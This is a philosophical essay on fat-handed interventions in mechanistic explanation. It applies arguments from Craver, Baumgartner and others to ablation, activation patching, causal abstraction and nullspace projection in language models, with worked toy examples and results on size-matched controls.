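The component passes each of the three experiments in some background, and its activity matches throughout, but influence does not pass through it from input to output in any background. No single background would let it pass all three, so Craver and colleagues could probably rule out this example by requiring conditions to stay the same across experiments. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test that holds the background fixed, blocks the other route and checks whether the input still affects the output.

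They also complain that the new criterion can't exclude anything. Craver and colleagues offer it only as a sufficient condition, because some constituents fail it. For example, both kidneys normally help regulate the concentration of a person's blood plasma, but removing one may not affect it because the other compensates. They say the 2007 test implied irrelevance only if manipulation failed in both directions. But mental tasks change blood flow in the brain, so on that reading the test can't show that blood flow is irrelevant, which is what Craver had used it to show.

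The two sides disagree most clearly about the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Pedalling doesn't change the bracket, but it can't move the bicycle without it. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a constituent that lies between pedalling and forward motion. Baumgartner and Casini reply that something unaffected by the input can't be causally between input and output. If standing conditions count, then so do gravity and moderate temperatures. Admitting only those that are parts of the bicycle would bring back the idea of the whole acting, which the 2021 account had removed. The No De-Coupling theory excludes the bracket, which seems wrong because the bicycle can't be ridden without it.

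## What the problem means for ablation and patching in language models

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply Woodward's theory of causation to language models. They warn that ablation tends to disturb more than its target. Because concepts share neurons, disabling a few neurons changes how activity interacts across the network. They cite Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) on how hard this makes it to interpret the effects of local damage. They prefer methods that edit a distributed pattern according to a hypothesis about what it represents.

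This is the worry behind fat-handedness, but Millière and Buckner never use the term in Part II or their companion chapter, and they cite none of Romero, Baumgartner, Gebharter or Kästner in either. Applying the fat-handedness arguments to ablation and patching is therefore a reconstruction, and Millière and Buckner might not accept all of it.

The comparison with biology is reasonable because interpretability researchers also look for mechanisms. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the phenomenon to be explained as a network's behaviour on some task, and the mechanism as the part of the network causally responsible for it, usually called a circuit. Kästner and Crook (2024) connected interpretability with mechanistic explanation, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) cite them in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* when arguing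 that the field seeks mechanisms in the philosophers' technical sense.

### When the phenomenon is the output

The 2016 proof concerns a whole that cannot change unless its parts do. Suppose the phenomenon is a model's output on one prompt, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin". When the model runs normally, this number changes only if some earlier activation changes, which can look like supervenience. But a researcher can overwrite the logits and leave every earlier activation as it was, whereas nobody can move the Mimosa's leaves while leaving all the parts of the movement unchanged.

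The activations cause the output, which is a later event. A component is therefore an ordinary cause of the output, and the cross-level proof does not apply.

On this view, a circuit resembles the worm's touch neuron in Craver's revised account. It lies causally between the prompt, which is the input, and the prediction, which is the output. Baumgartner and Casini would presumably repeat their complaint that this is only a search for the steps in a causal chain. Interpretability researchers can accept this, since their guiding ideal, as Millière and Buckner describe it, is to explain behaviour through a series of computational steps applied to the input.

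The situation is different when the phenomenon is a capacity, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. A capacity covers many prompts, and for a given architecture it cannot change unless the weights do. Suppose a researcher trains a model until it loses the capacity, then finds that one component behaves differently. The training changed the capacity by changing the weights, and it may have changed that component for unrelated reasons. This is the Mimosa problem again, so the finding does not show that the component contributed to the capacity.

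### When the target is computed from activations

Othello-GPT is a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) trained only on transcripts of Othello moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip a square, the model's predicted moves changed to ones legal on the altered board.

Let B be the variable "this square holds an opponent's piece", computed from the activations in one layer. B cannot change unless some of those activations change, so every intervention on B is fat-handed with respect to them. No experiment could show that B causes the activations it is computed from. But the researchers wanted to know how B affects the next move, and Woodward's 2011 exemption allows interventions on B for that purpose.

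The exemption is not enough if different activations can produce the same high-level value. Suppose a researcher defines V = a1 + a2, where a1 and a2 are activations, and the output is y = 2a1 + a2. Raising V by 1 through a1 raises the output by 2, but raising it by 1 through a2 raises the output by only 1, so V has no single effect on the output. If the output were y = 3a1 + 3a2, raising V by 1 would add 3 no matter which activations changed.

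Millière and Buckner end their discussion of interventions with causal abstraction, a framework that turns this into a test. A researcher writes down a simple causal model, assigns a group of neurons to each of its variables, and specifies how to translate activations into the variables' values. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions on both always give the same result after translation. The first version of V fails this test.

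For example, a researcher might think that a network that adds three numbers first adds the first two and stores their sum in a certain group of neurons. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces those neurons' activations with those from a run on 4, 5, 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and activation patching can serve as one. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the simple model agree. If they agree in every case, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network. Millière and Buckner expect only approximate abstraction for large models, but they think it can still be faithful enough for genuine explanation.

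A high score may not show which simple model is right. A rival hypothesis might be that the same neurons store the sum of the last two numbers. It predicts 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, so this experiment can distinguish the two. But if the second input had been 4, 5, 6, both would have predicted 12. The predictions match whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount from one input to the other, and a test set with many such pairs would support both hypotheses.

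Millière and Buckner make a similar point about real networks. Interchange interventions can often provide weaker evidence for other interpretations too, some of them incompatible with each other, so researchers need further justification for treating the best-supported one as correct. Although the edits to Othello-GPT succeeded, later research reported in their 2026 survey suggests that the model tracks the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent algorithm.

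### Edits that change a second feature

Same-level fat-handedness does more damage, as when zeroing one neuron in the two-neuron example also changed the reading of another feature. Editing distributed patterns is supposed to help. One method that Millière and Buckner describe at length is iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a concept from the activations.
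2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, where its prediction is always the same.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat to remove whatever information about the concept is still detectable.
4. Run the rest of the network and see whether performance falls.

Researchers used a version of this on the language model BERT to test whether it uses relative clause boundaries when choosing between singular and plural verbs. They pushed a masked verb's representation towards "inside a relative clause" or "outside a relative clause", rather than erasing that information, and measured the change in agreement errors.

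Millière and Buckner say that projection removes information correlated with the concept while preserving unrelated information. This works if the features' directions are at right angles, but they overlap in the two-neuron example. The best linear probe for feature 2 uses only neuron 2, so the first projection is identical to zeroing neuron 2 and misleads in the same way.

The second round removes feature 1 as well, because neuron 1 still contains some information about feature 2. If each feature is independently present in half of all inputs, a new probe can detect feature 2 from neuron 1 with 75% accuracy. The procedure therefore removes neuron 1's activation too, and the output falls to 0. A real network has far more dimensions and would normally lose a smaller share of its information. Still, a fall in performance after projection does not by itself show that the network was using the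 target concept.

The 2026 survey describes a better check. Suppose a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe classifies the activations as plural. The researcher shifts the activations towards singular, trying to leave other information intact, and checks whether the verb becomes singular. Indiscriminate damage is unlikely to correct such a specific error, but an edit might correct it by also shifting a second, correlated feature.

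Patching a subspace (one or a few directions in a layer, rather than the whole layer) can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that carries the feature. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023, according to Kousar and Zia's summary in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026).

For example, suppose two coordinates in a layer are (1, 0) on the France prompt and (−1, 0) on the Germany prompt. The first coordinate tracks the country, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second coordinate would make later layers favour "Paris", but it is 0 on both prompts. Other activations must therefore determine which city the model outputs.

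The researcher runs the Germany prompt and patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1), from the France run. This copies the sum of the two coordinates, which is 1, and keeps their difference from the Germany run, which is −1, so the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output moves towards "Paris". If the target was the coordinate that tracks the country, the patch is fat-handed, because it affects the output only through the other coordinate.

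Patching both coordinates shows the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), which does not change the output even though it copies more of the France run.

Rejecting every partly unused direction would be too strict, though, because a network may spread a feature over several coordinates, one of which later layers ignore. If the coordinates had been (1, 1) for France and (−1, −1) for Germany, the diagonal patch would have set the second one to 1, its normal value on the France prompt. The test is whether the coordinate that later layers use differs between the two prompts before patching.

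Horizontal surgicality suits these cases better than the proof about wholes and parts, because it limits an intervention to one direct change per level. It is also easier to check in a network than in a rat. Researchers can list every activation, though not every feature, and they know which activations the model computes at the same step, so they can avoid overlooking a neuron or mistaking a later effect for a simultaneous one.

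Levels are also harder to define. Removing feature 2 along its direction changes one feature but two neurons. If neurons count as a level below features, this edit fails the condition, and so does any edit to a feature that several neurons encode. Baumgartner and colleagues designed the condition for parts inside other parts, such as the transistors in an amplifier, but features share neurons. A sensible adaptation is to count changes only at the level the claim is about. This gives the same results for zeroing neuron 2 as Woodward's conditions.

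Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they deny that a network has a single correct division. If they are right, the same edit can be surgical under one division and fat-handed under another, so researchers have to say which division their claim is based on.

### Controls of the same size

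Ablating a component may also do damage that has little to do with what the component computed, because it disturbs the activations that later layers receive, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia measured this in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers, so their numbers may not hold for language models.

They replaced a block's output x with its average x̄ over 256 reference images, which amounts to adding the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x. As a control, they shuffled the components of Δ and added the result at the same place. Shuffling keeps the perturbation's size but removes its alignment with what the block computed. They ran both versions on 50,000 images, with ten different shuffles for each block.

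In MambaVision-T, which has 12 such blocks, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled control perturbations lowered it by nearly the same amount, on average 0.016 points more than ablation, with a 90% interval from 0.044 points more to 0.016 points less. Blocks whose ablation lowered accuracy more also tended to lower it more when perturbed at random, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

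The method can detect differences. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, some real ablations were up to 4.2 points worse than their controls. Ablating MambaVision's blocks does so little damage that there is less room for a difference, so Kousar and Zia also calculated a content share, which is roughly the size of the differences between the damage from real ablations and from shuffled controls, relative to the damage from real ablations.

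| Model | Average damage from ablating one block (points) | Content share |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 0.91 |

These results do not prove that the ablations harmed performance merely by disturbing later layers. A shuffled perturbation probably pushes the activations along other features' directions, so it may be fat-handed itself. Losing one feature and corrupting several others could reduce accuracy by the same amount by coincidence, though this is less plausible when the match holds across many blocks. The match also depends on the measure. Real and shuffled perturbations had different effects on the probability assigned to the correct class in almost every block, which Kousar and Zia interpret as a change in confidence rather than in how the model ranks the classes.

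Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the individual effects. Shuffled perturbations to the same blocks lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia kept the perturbations aligned with each other. Together, the blocks evidently carry important information that single ablations don't reveal.

### When later layers compensate

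In language models, later components partly restore the output when researchers ablate an earlier one. This is known as self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Suppose component A normally adds 2 to the correct answer's logit, and a later component B adds nothing. When a researcher ablates A, B adds 1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5.

B's response does not make the ablation fat-handed, because B responds only to the change in A's activation. The path through B therefore also runs through the target. The ablation correctly measures the total effect of removing A, which is −0.5, but this does not mean that A contributes only 0.5 when the network is intact.

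Self-repair is a problem for Baumgartner and Gebharter's approach, which assumes that a mechanism stays stable while researchers manipulate it. The weights stay the same after the ablation, but different components produce the answer. If B compensated completely, A would seem irrelevant, like the kidney in Craver's example. But in a network, the researcher can hold B at its value from the intact run while ablating A, and recover the full effect of −2.

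### What exact edits support

Millière and Buckner point out in the companion chapter that patching gives researchers more control than neuroscientists can currently have over brains. Researchers can also repeat an edit on the same prompt as often as they like. Many of the practical objections to experiments on biological mechanisms therefore don't apply to language models, at least for researchers with access to the weights, which companies often keep private.

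Exact control does not tell a researcher what the edited number represents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. They give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer.
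- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested.
- Counterfactual: on a particular prompt where the model complied, a specific change to the activations would have made it refuse.

Ablation and patching belong on the second rung of the causal ladder. They support claims about an edit's average effect on some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts. They do not show that a component is *the* mechanism, since other pathways might produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues also separate sufficiency from necessity, because a patch can be enough to change the output even if the model could produce the behaviour without the patched component.

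They argue that a claim about a concept needs evidence that rules out other interpretations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns features from those changes cannot separate the two. Even an exact edit to the resulting "sentiment" direction might then also change the topic.

To see how common such overstatement is, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. But they inferred each claim's strength largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and an author may use "encodes" without meaning anything causal, so some of these claims may not be overstatements.

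Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, though they leave open when patching answers counterfactual questions. Their view seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A researcher can find out what a model would have output with one activation changed by making that change and rerunning the model with the same prompt, weights and random choices. Finding out what the model would have output if it had represented sentiment differently is much harder, because the researcher first needs an edit that changes only the represented sentiment.
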